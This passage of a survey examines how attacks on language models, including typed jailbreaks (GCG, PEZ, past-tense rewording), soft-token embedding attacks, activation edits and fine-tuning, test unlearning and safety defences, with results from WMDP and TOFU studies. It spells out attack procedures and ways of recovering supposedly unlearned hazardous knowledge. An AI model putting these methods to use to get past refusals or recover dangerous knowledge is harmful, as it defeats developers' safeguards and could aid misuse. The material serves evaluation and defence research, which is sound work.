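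Carlini and colleagues conjectured that better text attacks would succeed against aligned chatbots, partly because image attacks worked so well. Later in 2023, another team proved them right by finding text attacks on open models that also worked on the largest commercial ones, as Schwinn and colleagues recount. The image attacks had correctly pointed to a weakness that people could exploit by typing. But because they worked on every model, they could not help predict which chatbots would be harder to attack with text.

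Positive controls can be too easy as well as too hard. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns against validating a medical test on very sick patients and very healthy volunteers, since doctors will mostly use it on people in between. It cites a review of 184 studies that found that those recruiting patients and healthy controls separately overstated a test's performance about threefold. A tester who plants a blatant flaw in a model and finds it may likewise overestimate the chance of finding a subtle one.

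Testers can also look for "hardness inversion", which takes less work than planting a flaw. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) uses this term for results in which a model seems to resist a strictly more powerful attacker better than a weaker one. Such a result means the tester missed the more powerful attacker's best attack.

### Failing through the same mechanism

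A test can satisfy both kinds of control and still mislead if the stress breaks the model in a way that real use never would. Engineers face this problem in accelerated life testing, where they expose a product to more use, heat or voltage than customers would and then estimate how long it will last under normal conditions.

The simplest way to accelerate a test is to use the product more often. *A Review of Accelerated Test Models* (Escobar and Meeker, 2006) gives the example of a washing-machine bearing with a median life of 12 years at eight loads a week. At 112 loads a week, its median life is about ten months. If wear depends only on the number of loads, simple arithmetic converts the test result to a lifetime in normal use.

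Heat is more complicated, because the engineer needs a model of how it causes the failure. If the cause is a chemical reaction, the Arrhenius equation often gives the factor by which a higher temperature speeds it up:

AF = exp[(E/k) · (1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

The temperatures are absolute, k is Boltzmann's constant, and E is an energy that depends on the reaction. *A Statistical Perspective on Highly Accelerated Testing* (Thomas, 2015) describes a battery that might keep for ten years at 25°C but only six months at 55°C. This factor of 20 implies an E of about 0.84 electronvolts. With this value, the equation predicts a storage life of about two years at 40°C. The prediction holds only if the same reaction limits the battery's life at all three temperatures.

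Escobar and Meeker's first guideline is that the test must produce the same kind of failure as normal use. They describe an experiment on light-emitting diodes at various temperatures and currents. At the harshest setting, 130°C and 40 milliamps, the diodes began to fail in a new way. When engineers at first included those results, they got physically impossible estimates of the diodes' life in normal use.

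Ignoring the guideline can be expensive. Thomas retells a case in which an engineer put a television transformer under high stress and found a new way for it to fail. A redesign corrected the fault, but hundreds of thousands of the old transformers had already gone into service, and none ever failed that way.

More stress can also hide a fault. In stress voiding, small gaps grow in a chip's wiring until the circuit breaks. Thomas reports that raising the stress sometimes prevents this defect instead of speeding it up. A chip could then survive a harsh test but fail under a milder level of the same stress.

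Because of such cases, engineers distinguish using a harsh test to find flaws from using it to estimate reliability. To find flaws, they trace each failure to its cause and ask whether that cause could arise in normal use. To estimate reliability, they need a trustworthy model of how failure depends on stress, and the estimate gets worse the further the stress is from normal. Escobar and Meeker cite one specialist's view that speeding up a failure tenfold can be reasonable, but much larger factors "tend to be figments of the imagination".

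Language models have no equivalent of the Arrhenius equation, so attacks on them are better suited to finding flaws than to estimating how often a model will fail. Even when looking for flaws, a tester needs to ask what the attack changed. In the WMDP case, the typed prefix was meant to keep the RMU model from recognising a hazardous topic. If retraining on ten harmless passages restored the knowledge by weakening the same recognition, the retraining result was a good reason to look for such a prefix. If retraining worked in a way that no prompt can reproduce, the result resembles the transformer's failure, at least for a model that users can reach only through prompts.

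### Small pixel changes and real images

Image recognition is an example of a field that relied on one stress test for years. In 2013, researchers found that pixel changes too small for a person to notice could make a classifier mislabel a picture. Other researchers then proposed hundreds of defences. The standard test gave the attacker full knowledge of the classifier, which is more than most real attackers would have, but allowed only small changes to the picture, when real attackers could make much larger ones.

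Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would need their changes to be invisible, and found no compelling example. People who stream a pay-per-view boxing match illegally can crop the picture or film a television screen, because their viewers don't mind. Someone trying to fool self-driving cars could knock over a stop sign, without needing the subtle alterations that many papers imagined.

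Gilmer and colleagues then attacked the leading defence for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. As of 2018, despite many attempts, nobody had broken this defence under the standard rules, which limit the size of the change to an image. They ignored this limit and altered only the background, so that the digit stayed readable. The defended classifier misclassified every altered image. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle also worked well, typically after about six tries, and required no knowledge of the classifier. Containment had failed, because a realistic attacker could make changes that the standard rules did not allow.

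Many defences also made classifiers less accurate on ordinary pictures. An attacker who submitted unaltered pictures until the classifier got one wrong would therefore have needed fewer attempts, on average, against the defended version.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, asked whether robustness to artificial changes carries over to differences that arise without any attacker, such as a new set of photographs. They tested 204 models under 213 conditions. More accurate models tend to do better on any set of pictures, so the researchers needed to separate robustness from general accuracy. They defined effective robustness as

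ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

where acc₁ is a model's accuracy on the standard pictures, acc₂ is its accuracy on the new ones, and β(acc₁) is the accuracy on the new ones that is typical of ordinary models with the same acc₁. If ordinary models that score 80% on the standard pictures typically score 68% on the new ones, a model that scores 80% and 71% has an effective robustness of three points.

Robustness to small pixel attacks had a correlation of −0.05 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a fresh set of photographs collected to match a standard test, so it had no predictive value. Robustness to artificial corruptions such as blur, noise and fog did only slightly better, at 0.24. One likely reason is that models varied little in effective robustness. Almost every model scored close to what its ordinary accuracy implied, and the most notable exceptions beat that figure by only one or two points.

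Robustness carried over better to video. Taori and colleagues scored each model on the worst of several neighbouring frames, which look nearly identical to the human eye. Models trained to resist small pixel attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set of videos and 4.9 on another. This fits the idea of a shared mechanism, since neighbouring frames also differ only slightly. However, among models of one common design, those trained this way were on average 8.5 points less accurate than their ordinary counterparts on the worst frames of the first set, and 0.7 points less accurate on the second.

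One result fits the idea less well. On a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, a model with this kind of training had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and was 5.7 points more accurate than the same model without it. A sculpture of a dog differs from a photograph of one by much more than a slight change in each pixel. Judging by appearance whether two kinds of stress share a mechanism is therefore risky, and researchers need to measure whether robustness to one predicts robustness to the other.

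### The case for simple proxy tests

Schwinn and colleagues argued in 2025 that research on language models risked repeating the mistakes of image-recognition research, with even less reliable measurements. In a typical test, researchers collect many kinds of harmful request, run an attack that pursues a stand-in goal (such as making the model start its answer with agreement), and ask another language model to judge the result. Any of these steps can introduce errors. Schwinn and colleagues cite evidence that these judges are often only slightly more accurate than random guessing. Some collections also include requests to reproduce copyrighted text, which some models do without any attack because their developers never trained them to refuse.

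They proposed that researchers also use narrow tasks with a clear measure of success. One is to make a model use slurs, which a program can detect far more easily than it can judge harm in general. Another is to extract a key from a model trained to keep it secret unless the prompt contains a hidden trigger. The researchers know that a working prompt exists, so an attack program that cannot extract the key is too weak. This task is a positive control like the one Carlini and colleagues built, but its measure of success is closer to getting past a refusal. Companies could release such models with defences like those in their products, which academics otherwise cannot study.

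The paper's main objection to simple tasks is that they may widen the gap between research and real threats. A real attacker has to get past input filters, output filters and account monitoring as well as the model, and may find a weakness in how these defenses work together, so progress on a simple task could create a false sense of security. People found that rewording a harmful request in the past tense, or just asking politely, got past the refusals of most leading models, and the automated attacks of the time had missed both tricks.

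This objection is strong against using a simple task to show that a chatbot is safe, but much weaker against using one to compare attack programs. Schwinn and colleagues mainly intended the comparison, and described their proposal as a complement to realistic tests. Even as a comparison, the hidden key covers only part of what attackers do. Finding an arbitrary trigger requires searching a huge number of strings efficiently, whereas the past-tense trick required insight into what the developers' training had probably left out. An attacker who is excellent at one may therefore fail at the other.

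## Attacks on embeddings and activations

Programs that search for harmful prompts often miss weaknesses, as ARCA and GBDA did on problems with known solutions. Embedding attacks, by contrast, nearly always succeed, even on models that have nothing to reveal, so we may learn little about a model from a successful attack.

### How an embedding attack works

The attacker leaves the model's weights as they are and changes the vectors that enter its first layer. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, went about it like this:

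1. Turn the request into embeddings and add one or more extra vectors after it. These are the soft tokens.
2. Choose a target response, such as "Sure, here is a guide on how to hack into a secure network".
3. Run the model and calculate the loss, a number that falls as the target becomes more probable.
4. Work out how the loss depends on each number in the extra vectors, and shift every number a little in the direction that lowers it.
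5. Repeat until the model starts its answer with the target, then let it continue by itself.

In symbols, each step replaces the extra vectors e with

e − α · sign(∇L(F(x, e), y))

where x is the embedded request, y is the target, F is the model, L is the loss and ∇ is its gradient with respect to e. The sign function keeps only the direction of each change, so every number moves by the same small amount α.

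A text attack can't change its input in small steps, because replacing a token changes thousands of numbers in its vector at once. The gradient describes the effect of small changes, so it is a poor guide to the effect of a replacement. GCG and similar programs therefore run the model on many replacement tokens to find ones that lower the loss. An embedding attack can follow the gradient in small steps. With 20 extra vectors of 4,096 numbers each, it adjusts all 81,920 numbers in a single step.

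Schwinn and colleagues' embedding attack needed nine steps on average to get a compliant opening to a harmful request, and they estimated that comparable text attacks took about ten thousand times longer. One set of vectors, trained on 130 requests, also worked on 93.6% of the requests it had not been trained on. They counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, so this figure includes some useless answers.

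An attack on activations works the same way but further into the model, for example by adding a vector to the output of the fifth layer. Fewer layers then process the attacker's change, which makes it easier to force a particular answer.

### Interrogating an unlearned model

Schwinn and colleagues also proposed embedding attacks as an "interrogation" tool for models that had undergone unlearning. They mainly tested a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. They used GPT-4 to write 55 questions with short answers. The original model answered 34.5% of them correctly, and the unlearned model answered 3.6%. Under the best embedding attack, the unlearned model answered 30.9% correctly.

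Each target was an opening that agreed to answer the question but did not reveal the answer, so those answers had to come from the model rather than the attackers.

The comparison still favors the attack. The 3.6% and 34.5% come from one answer per question, whereas an attack counted as successful if any of its attempts produced the right answer. The 30.9% also includes answers that appeared only in text Schwinn and colleagues read out from the model's intermediate layers. The best attack recovered 25.5% in the model's actual output.

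Asking the same question repeatedly worked about as well as the embedding attack. When asked each question 100 times with the sampling randomness turned up, the unlearned model answered 27.8% of the questions correctly at least once. Anyone who can change the sampling settings can do this with typed prompts, so the embedding attack extracted little from this model that a patient user could not have.

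The experiment had no comparison model that had never seen the books, so we can't tell how many of the right answers were lucky guesses. Given a hundred attempts at a question with a short answer, a model could easily get it right by chance.

### The case against embedding attacks as an audit

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) made the missing comparison in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, using TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. A model released before TOFU cannot know the answers unless someone trains it on them.

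They compared three kinds of model: an ordinary one, one trained on TOFU, and models trained on TOFU and then put through one of seven unlearning methods. For each question, they added a soft token and trained it for up to 3,000 steps to make the model give the exact reference answer. If that failed, they kept doubling the number of soft tokens, up to 16. They reasoned that if unlearning had removed the answers, an unlearned model should need more soft tokens than the TOFU-trained model that had not gone through unlearning.

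| Model | Soft tokens needed, Llama 2 | Soft tokens needed, Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Never trained on TOFU | 3.07 | 3.11 |
| Trained on TOFU | 2.95 | 3.21 |
| Trained on TOFU, then unlearned (range over seven methods) | 3.06 to 3.40 | 3.11 to 3.33 |

The soft-token attack extracted every answer from every model with about equal ease, including models never trained on the invented authors. With up to 10,000 steps, one or two soft tokens were always enough. An auditor who saw only the unlearned models would have concluded that all seven unlearning methods had failed, and would have concluded the same about a model that had never learned the information.

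The statistical tests are less conclusive than the averages. Chen and colleagues found no significant difference between any two models, but the number of soft tokens varied so much from question to question (the standard deviations are as large as the averages) that they could have missed a small difference. They also treated the models' results as independent samples, although every model was tested on the same questions, so comparing the models question by question would have been more sensitive. Still, an audit is of little practical use if it can only distinguish models that know the information from models that don't by a fraction of a soft token.

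Their second experiment shows that the attack can make a model produce text it never memorised. They generated strings of random characters, which no model could have memorised, and trained soft tokens to produce them without a question in the prompt. A single soft token was enough for strings of 150 characters, longer than any text in TOFU, and ten were enough for strings of over 400. Some runs got stuck, but no string needed more than ten restarts. They didn't try longer strings because of computing costs, so the true limit is higher.

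Chen and colleagues used answer-forcing, making the full answer the target, whereas Schwinn and colleagues targeted only an agreement to answer. Chen and colleagues' result therefore rules out answer-forcing as a use of embedding attacks, but not Schwinn and colleagues' earlier interrogation, which can instead be criticized for lacking a control.

It also doesn't show that the seven methods worked. Chen and colleagues note that simple rewording defeats most of them. When they tested the Harry Potter model with prompts reworded by hand and put in the usual chat format, it produced everything it was supposed to have forgotten. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) found that simple prompting strategies raised accuracy on unlearning benchmarks by up to 1,750%, so the starting score in that case must have been very low. A verdict of "failed" was right for those models, and a tester could have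 reached it with ordinary text.

### How much a free vector can carry

Chen and colleagues explain their result through prompt tuning, an alternative to fine-tuning that takes less compute. A developer leaves the weights unchanged, trains a few soft tokens on many examples of a task, and puts those tokens in front of every input. An embedding attack on a single question is prompt tuning with one training example, which is also the test example. It is therefore not surprising that the model can give the answer the soft tokens were trained to produce.

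The remaining puzzle is how one vector can hold so much. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, give an upper limit on the number of tokens L that a model could reproduce from one vector:

L ≤ d · b / log₂ V

Here d is the number of numbers in the vector, b is the number of bits in each, and V is the vocabulary size. A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each holds 65,536 bits. Specifying one token from a vocabulary of 128,256 takes about 17 bits, so the limit is about 3,860 tokens.

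They then measured how close a real model comes to the theoretical limit. They froze Llama-3.1-8B, put one trainable vector in front of a text, and trained the vector until the model reproduced the text with at least 99% accuracy. This worked for passages of up to 1,568 tokens from published books and up to 792 tokens of random words. Random words are harder to reproduce because the model can't use the patterns of English to fill in what the vector leaves out. By their measure of information, the vector supplied between 4,500 and 4,900 bits in either case, about 7% of what it could hold in theory.

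The books were old enough to be in the model's training data, so as a control the researchers also tested fan fiction that had appeared online only after the model's release. The limit was again 1,568 tokens. Whether the model had seen a text before made no noticeable difference. Chen and colleagues had found the same with much shorter texts.

By the same arithmetic, an embedding attacker can put far more information into one input position than a user can. Chen and colleagues drew each random character from a set of 94, so a string of 150 characters carries about 983 bits, which fits easily into one vector. A token from Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 carries about 15 bits. If the model always picks its most probable token, each prompt leads to exactly one output, so 20-token prompts, which carry about 300 bits, can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible strings. Covering them all would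 take at least 66 tokens. A user could also type out the string and ask the model to repeat it, but that would not show that the model had revealed anything.

In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) applied this kind of counting to a text attack, the 100-token prefix that Łucki and colleagues used to raise the RMU model's biology score to 53.9%. The prefix could hold about 1,500 bits, and giving the correct letter for 55% of roughly 1,300 questions takes about 1,430 bits. They argue that the prefix could therefore have contained the answers.

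The prefix had room for the answers, but it is hard to see how they would have got there. Łucki and colleagues trained it on fewer than ten questions, whose answers amount to 20 bits at most, and the search had no access to the other questions. To support their view that the prefix supplied knowledge, Feng and colleagues trained a small model on the whole biology test until it had memorised the answers. They used that model and seven questions to search for a prefix, then gave the prefix to the original small model. Its score rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. The prefix might have carried over knowledge from the trained model, or it might just have made a weak model better at multiple-choice tests. Repeating the search with a model that had memorised wrong answers would help to decide between the two explanations.

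When they scored the RMU model's written answers instead of the letter it assigned the highest probability, accuracy with the prefix was only 26.3%, little better than without it. This simpler finding is more damaging because a malicious user needs the written answer. The prefix is therefore good evidence that some knowledge survived in the model, but weaker evidence than it first seems that someone typing prompts could use it.

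### Whether every output has an input

Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, prove that the standard design of modern language models is surjective, meaning that every possible output has at least one input that produces it, provided the attacker can choose the input embeddings freely. This seems to imply that no model can ever be safe from such attacks.

The core of the proof is short. Each part of such a model takes a vector x, rescales it to a standard size, performs some calculation f on the rescaled version, and adds the result back to x:

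g(x) = x + f(LN(x))

LN stands for the rescaling. Because its output never exceeds a certain size, neither does f's contribution. Call that maximum M. To get a desired output y, the attacker needs an x for which

x = y − f(LN(x))

The right-hand side lies within a distance M of y for every x, so it maps a large enough ball into itself. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem states that any continuous map of this kind has at least one fixed point, and that point is the x the attacker needs. The result still holds when the parts are stacked, because the attacker can work backwards from the last to the first.

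The argument makes no assumptions about training, so its conclusion holds however much safety training a model has had. As a demonstration, Jiang and Haghtalab made GPT-2, a model from 2019, output a 37-word sentence from a 2025 *New York Times* article. They point out that courts and researchers often treat a model's ability to reproduce a passage as a sign that it trained on that passage, and that this inference fails when the inputs can be chosen freely.

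None of this applies to typed prompts, because a vocabulary has a finite number of tokens and the input that the theorem guarantees will almost never consist of their vectors. Jiang and Haghtalab acknowledge this, though in their abstract they write more broadly of "unavoidable vulnerability". The theorem also assumes one input vector for each output token, with all the outputs read at once. A chatbot instead produces one token at a time and feeds each back in as the next input. Jiang and Haghtalab prove that a simplified version of this process is never surjective, because each output vector must lie within a fixed distance of the previous one.

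Developers can't rely on that second theorem for reassurance either, because it concerns exact output vectors. An attacker only needs the right token to get the highest score at each step, and a great many vectors would achieve that. Chen and colleagues' models generated their random strings one token at a time.

The attacker's prior knowledge matters more in practice. An attacker who uses surjectivity directly must already have the harmful text, so the model adds nothing. Surjectivity is more useful to someone who wants a robot arm to follow a known destructive path, because the output itself does the damage. Jiang and Haghtalab add that an attacker can force a harmless opening such as "Sure, the answer is" and let the model continue, which may produce information the attacker did not have. Only this version of the attack is worth running to test a claim about what information a model contains.

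### Making the test informative again

The most useful fix is to train one perturbation (one set of soft tokens) on some questions and test it on others. A vector fitted to the first group can't contain the answers to the second, since its training didn't depend on them. Schwinn and colleagues tested the Harry Potter model this way, training a universal perturbation on a quarter of the questions. It recovered 28.6% of the answers to the rest, nearly as many as the 30.9% recovered without the split. Universal perturbations also did better than ones fitted to a single question, whose best result was 25.5%, probably because fitting to one question optimizes the target opening and makes the text after it worse. Adding more soft tokens also lowered the recovery rate, even though it makes the attacker stronger.

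*Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), a benchmark for models that take both images and text, follows the same principle. In one of its attacks, the tester learns a single change to the pixels from one set of images and applies it to a separate set. In others, an altered image may contain the question but never the answer. The benchmark also reports how the attacks affect matched examples that the model was not supposed to forget. Users can upload images, so this attacker is closer to a realistic one than an attacker who edits embeddings.

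Using separate questions is not enough if they share clues. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, Easley and Farquhar (2025) gave TOFU's multiple-choice questions to Gemma 2 9B, which had not been trained on the invented authors. It still answered more than 63% correctly. Only one of the six options for a question about an author's use of her Chilean background mentioned Chile without calling the answer mistaken. They discarded such questions, but could spot the problem only because they had tested a model known not to have learned about the invented authors.

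That is a reason to run the same test on a control model and report the difference. If Chen and colleagues' attack had recovered 90% of the answers from an unlearned model and 20% from the control, most of the 90% would have been knowledge the model still had. Without such a control, evaluators can check whether the attack can also make the model produce random strings. If it can, then getting a particular harmful text out of the model doesn't show that the model knew it.

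Another option is to weaken the attacker. Easley and Farquhar tested jailbreak defences with an embedding attack and found that, without limits, it "essentially always" succeeded against every defence. They first considered the usual limit, on how far the vectors may move, but successful attacks had hardly changed the vectors' length or direction, so a distance limit would not have been useful. Instead, they let the attacker change only some of the numbers in each vector, in the strictest case 112 of 3,584. They also ignored any gradient smaller than a set threshold, which made the attacker's control coarser.

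They think of both limits as restricting how many bits the attacker can use. Feng and colleagues make a related proposal, that every evaluation should state an "injection budget", the amount of information its attacks could put into the model. Even the strictest limit allows a large budget. Its 112 numbers, at 16 bits each, hold 1,792 bits, about a hundred times as much as one token from Gemma's vocabulary of roughly 256,000.

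Both limits have drawbacks. Someone who can change only 112 numbers in a vector can't turn it into the vector of another word, because words differ in nearly all of their numbers, so this attacker is no longer stronger than a user who types. The tester has given up containment to avoid saturation, and a pass no longer implies anything about prompts. The threshold also makes the attacker ignore small gradients, so a defence that merely shrank the gradients would seem to resist the attack without being any harder to break for an attacker who could use them.

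With these limits, the attack can still rank defences or show that one of them makes the attacker work harder, but it can't show that a model is safe from users.

### Training against internal attacks

A developer can also use a relaxed adversary to improve a model. In latent adversarial training, an adversary perturbs the model's activations during training, and the model is trained to behave well anyway. This method is the closest practical equivalent to Christiano's pseudo-inputs, because the adversary specifies an internal state that would lead to bad behaviour without having to find a text that produces it.

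Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, write it as two nested problems:

min over θ of Σᵢ max over δᵢ of L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ), with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε

The early layers f turn an input xᵢ into activations, and the later layers g turn those activations into an output. For each example, the adversary looks for the disturbance δᵢ to the activations, no larger than ε, that maximizes the loss. The developer then adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss under that disturbance, and the two steps alternate. Ordinary adversarial training has the same form but adds the disturbance to the input xᵢ.

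Casper and colleagues used attacks on activations to guard against unforeseen failures, including ones set off by ordinary inputs, rather than against attackers who can edit activations. They argue that some activations can't arise from any real input because a layer is typically not surjective. Jiang and Haghtalab's theorem contradicts the claim about surjectivity for models built like GPT, but the conclusion still holds because real text supplies only a finite number of the possible input vectors. An adversary that edits activations can therefore cover failures that a search of inputs would miss, but it may also waste the model's capacity on states that never occur.

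Casper and colleagues compared latent training with ordinary adversarial training by how well each combined accuracy on normal data with resistance to attack. For an image classifier facing 18 kinds of attack that it had not trained on, latent training brought a 68% larger improvement. They also tested a text classifier on the task from Ziegler and colleagues' experiment, recognising descriptions of injuries, using deceptive examples that people had written. There, latent training improved on training with disturbed embeddings by only 1.1%. Casper and colleagues chose the layer to disturb by trying several and keeping one that did well, which tends to favour latent training.

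One kind of adversarial training on small pixel changes left an image classifier more vulnerable to other attacks. In some set-ups, both ordinary and latent adversarial training made a language model more responsive to a deliberately planted backdoor.

In that first version, the adversary only tried to raise the loss. Sheshadri and colleagues, also in 2024, had it look for a small disturbance that produces a specific harmful output, which training then penalises. Several groups, including Xhonneux and colleagues, trained on disturbed embeddings instead. Easley and Farquhar object that such methods assume all dangerous states lie within a fixed distance of normal ones, which nobody has shown.

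Their own method, AdLIRA, drops the assumption and repeats two training stages. The first, LIRA, trains the middle third of a model's layers so that a harmful request leads to the same response as a similar harmless one, or as the plain version of the request that the model already refuses. The second trains the first third of the layers to undo this by finding new internal representations of the request that bring back the harmful answer. Because this adversary changes weights, it is stronger than one that adds a limited disturbance.

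They tested the results with the restricted embedding attack and with PEZ, a text attack. PEZ also adjusts vectors by gradient, but before every step it replaces each vector with that of the nearest real token, so the result is text a user could type. PEZ added 60 tokens to each request and counted as successful if any of up to ten versions worked.

| Version of Gemma 2 9B | Embedding attack succeeds | Text attack succeeds |
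|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 95.3% | 57.1% |
| Gradient difference (trained to make harmful answers less likely) | 93.9% | 44.5% |
| Circuit breakers (trained to disrupt its activations on harmful requests) | 93.7% | 22.2% |
| LIRA | 75.0% | 19.0% |
| AdLIRA | 49.2% | 1.5% |

The last two rows are the best evidence here that training against an internal adversary protects against text attacks. Adding the adversarial stage cut the success rate of text attacks from 19.0% to 1.5%, although the model never trained on text produced by PEZ. The model did not start refusing harmless requests, and its score on a general-knowledge test fell by only 0.2 points.

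The embedding attack did less well as a test. It ranked the five versions in the same order as the text attack, but the first three are so close together that their order may be due to chance. A tester who relied on it would have concluded that circuit breakers achieved nothing, even though they had cut successful text attacks by more than half. That conclusion would have been wrong for a model that people can reach only by typing. Five versions of one model can't establish how often the two kinds of attack agree, which Che and colleagues examined across 65 models.

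The embedding attack is not an upper bound on what attackers can do, although Easley and Farquhar describe it as one. This holds even when the attacker may change every number in the embedding vectors. By their description, the attack altered the vectors of the request itself, whereas PEZ used 60 additional tokens and several attempts. PEZ could therefore find a prompt that the embedding attack can't reach.

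Text attacks got through every defence in the table. More than a fifth of the requests succeeded against circuit breakers, and even AdLIRA failed on a few. PEZ is also a fairly weak attack, since it found no working prompt for 43% of the requests on the ordinary model with no special defence. Casper and colleagues list many other ways past a model's refusals, including persuasion, assumed personas, encoded requests and languages that are rare in the training data. PEZ searches for odd strings of tokens and covers none of these, so the 1.5% applies to only one kind of attack and can't support the claim that no prompt works.

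## Whether tampering attacks predict prompt attacks

Testing whether tampering results carry over to prompt attacks requires attacking the same models in both ways. Che and colleagues ran the most direct such test, and other researchers have since studied parts of the question on other models.

### Sixty-five models and eleven attacks

Che and colleagues applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each with 1,600 passages of hazardous biology. They kept eight checkpoints (copies of the model saved at intervals during training) from each method and added one model published by other researchers, for a total of 65. They ran 11 attacks on every model and recorded how many percentage points each attack added to its WMDP-Bio score.

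Five of the attacks changed only the prompt. GCG, AutoPrompt and BEAST are programs that search for effective strings of tokens. In a version of PAIR, a second language model wrote an addition to the questions and revised it based on the results. The fifth was a preface that the researchers wrote by hand, which presented the questions as an expert-checked answer key.

The other six were tampering attacks. One altered the embeddings, another altered the activations at layer 5, and a third, pruning, deleted the 15% of weights that seemed to matter least. The remaining three fine-tuned the model, one on Wikipedia text ("benign" fine-tuning) and two on biology papers. Of those two, one used LoRA and the other adjusted all the weights. Like a universal perturbation, each attack had to work on every question, which guards against answer-forcing.

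Nobody can test a model against an attack that doesn't exist yet. Che and colleagues therefore used the five prompt attacks as stand-ins for unforeseen ones, and asked how well someone who had run only the tampering attacks would have predicted their success. Tampering was also much cheaper. GCG needed at least 5,120 runs of the model, whereas the fine-tuning attacks took at most 50 training steps. (The article gives the maximum as 16 steps, but its list of settings goes up to 50.)

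### Ranking models and overestimating their weakness

Suppose a tampering attack adds T points to a model's score, and the best prompt attack adds P points. T is a correlated proxy for P if models with a high T tend to have a high P. It is a conservative proxy if T is at least as large as P for every model. A proxy can have one of these properties without the other. For example, a test that gave every model the maximum score would be conservative but could not rank the models, while one that always gave a tenth of P would rank them perfectly but underestimate P.

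Che and colleagues found that some tampering attacks tracked the effects of prompt attacks, while others gave conservative estimates of them. The embedding attack, the layer-5 attack, pruning and benign fine-tuning were in the first group, and tended to add more points to the models that prompts also affected more. The two attacks that fine-tuned on biology papers were in the second. The better of the two matched or beat the best of the five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 models.

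Co-authors at the UK AI Security Institute also ran their own attack, without sharing its details with the rest of the team. The better fine-tuning attack matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models. The correlations were weaker for this attack, and were strongest for pruning and benign fine-tuning.

The results for the best checkpoint from each method illustrate how an attack can be conservative and still rank models poorly.

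| Unlearning method | WMDP-Bio score, no attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% |
| RepNoise (makes activations on hazardous text resemble noise) | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| ELM (imitates a model ignorant of the subject) | 24% | 38% | 71% |
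| Circuit breakers | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| TAR (trains against simulated fine-tuning attacks) | 28% | 29% | 36% |
| PB&J (filters out activations that hazardous text relies on) | 31% | 32% | 64% |

Tampering attacks outperformed prompt attacks in every row. They added 34 points on average, compared with 4.5 for prompt attacks, so they gave a conservative but very loose estimate of how well prompt attacks would do.

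Ranking models by their resistance to tampering could mislead about their resistance to prompts. Prompts added eight points to the RMU model and tampering added 31. For the model with circuit breakers, the gains were two and 40. A company using the tampering results to choose between these two for a chatbot would have picked the one that was weaker against prompts. Across all eight methods, the rank correlation between the two sets of gains is only about 0.3, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. That figure is rough, because five of the eight gains from prompts are only one or two points, too small to rank reliably.

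The kind of proxy a tester needs depends on the claim. A correlated proxy is enough to choose the more robust of two models, but claiming that no prompt will recover more than a certain amount requires a conservative one, meaning an attack that recovers at least as much as any prompt could. The more the proxy overestimates what prompts can recover, the more often models that prompts can't break will fail the test.

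### What the attacks have in common

Che and colleagues also looked for signs that the 11 attacks exploit the same weaknesses. They arranged the gains in a grid, with a row for each model and a column for each attack, and applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of columns, called components, that capture the most variation between rows. Three components accounted for 89% of the variation. If the attacks had been unrelated and equally variable, three components would have accounted for 27%, or somewhat more in a sample of this size.

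The attacks overlap, but much of the overlap may be among the prompt attacks. The success rates of the five prompt attacks correlated with one another at 0.78 to 0.97, so the five behaved almost like a single attack. The correlations between prompt and tampering attacks were generally weaker and more varied.

The 89% figure also depends more on some attacks than others. Che and colleagues describe centring the columns but not rescaling them, and variance grows with the square of a difference. An attack whose gains typically vary by ten points therefore counts 25 times as much as one whose gains vary by two. The three components could reach 89% by fitting the fine-tuning attacks closely, even if they fit the prompt attacks rather badly.

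The largest component separated the two biology fine-tuning attacks, which gave the conservative estimates, from all the others. When Che and colleagues grouped the attacks by similarity, pruning and benign fine-tuning were next to the prompt attacks that don't use gradients, possibly because all of these disturb the model without training it on biology, so their success depends on how fragile the unlearning is.

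### Predicting the worst prompt attack

A tester who has already run some prompt attacks may still learn something from tampering. Che and colleagues used linear regression to predict the gain from the most effective prompt attack on each model, given the gains from a few other attacks. When they used four predictors, allowing tampering attacks among them raised the predictions' accuracy from r = 0.77 to r = 0.83. If r is the usual correlation coefficient, the share of variance explained rose from 59% to 69%. But the appendix reports this comparison in R², which is already a share of variance, so the rise may instead be from 77% to 83%.

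The researchers tested the fit on held-out models in a demanding way. They left out every model from one unlearning method, fitted the regression to the rest, predicted results for the omitted models, and repeated this for each method. This is much like the situation of an evaluator who receives a model trained by an unfamiliar method. They also withheld each prompt attack in turn from the predictors.

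The comparison nevertheless favoured tampering. For each number of predictors, Che and colleagues reported the set that scored best on the held-out models. With one of the six prompt attacks withheld (the sixth being the institute's), there are five possible sets of four prompt attacks, but 330 sets of four attacks of any kind. The best of the 330 can't do worse than the best of the five, because the 330 include those five, and it will usually do better even if the extra attacks add little information. Che and colleagues also note that each of the five best sets of three predictors included a tampering attack, but so did 200 of the 220 possible sets.

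They also point to a bias in the other direction. The two most effective prompt attacks, GCG and AutoPrompt, correlate at 0.88, so withholding one removes little information. A truly new prompt attack might resemble the known ones less, and adding tampering attacks might then improve the prediction more. When the target was the average prompt attack instead of the worst one, adding tampering attacks did not consistently help.

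### How far the result reaches

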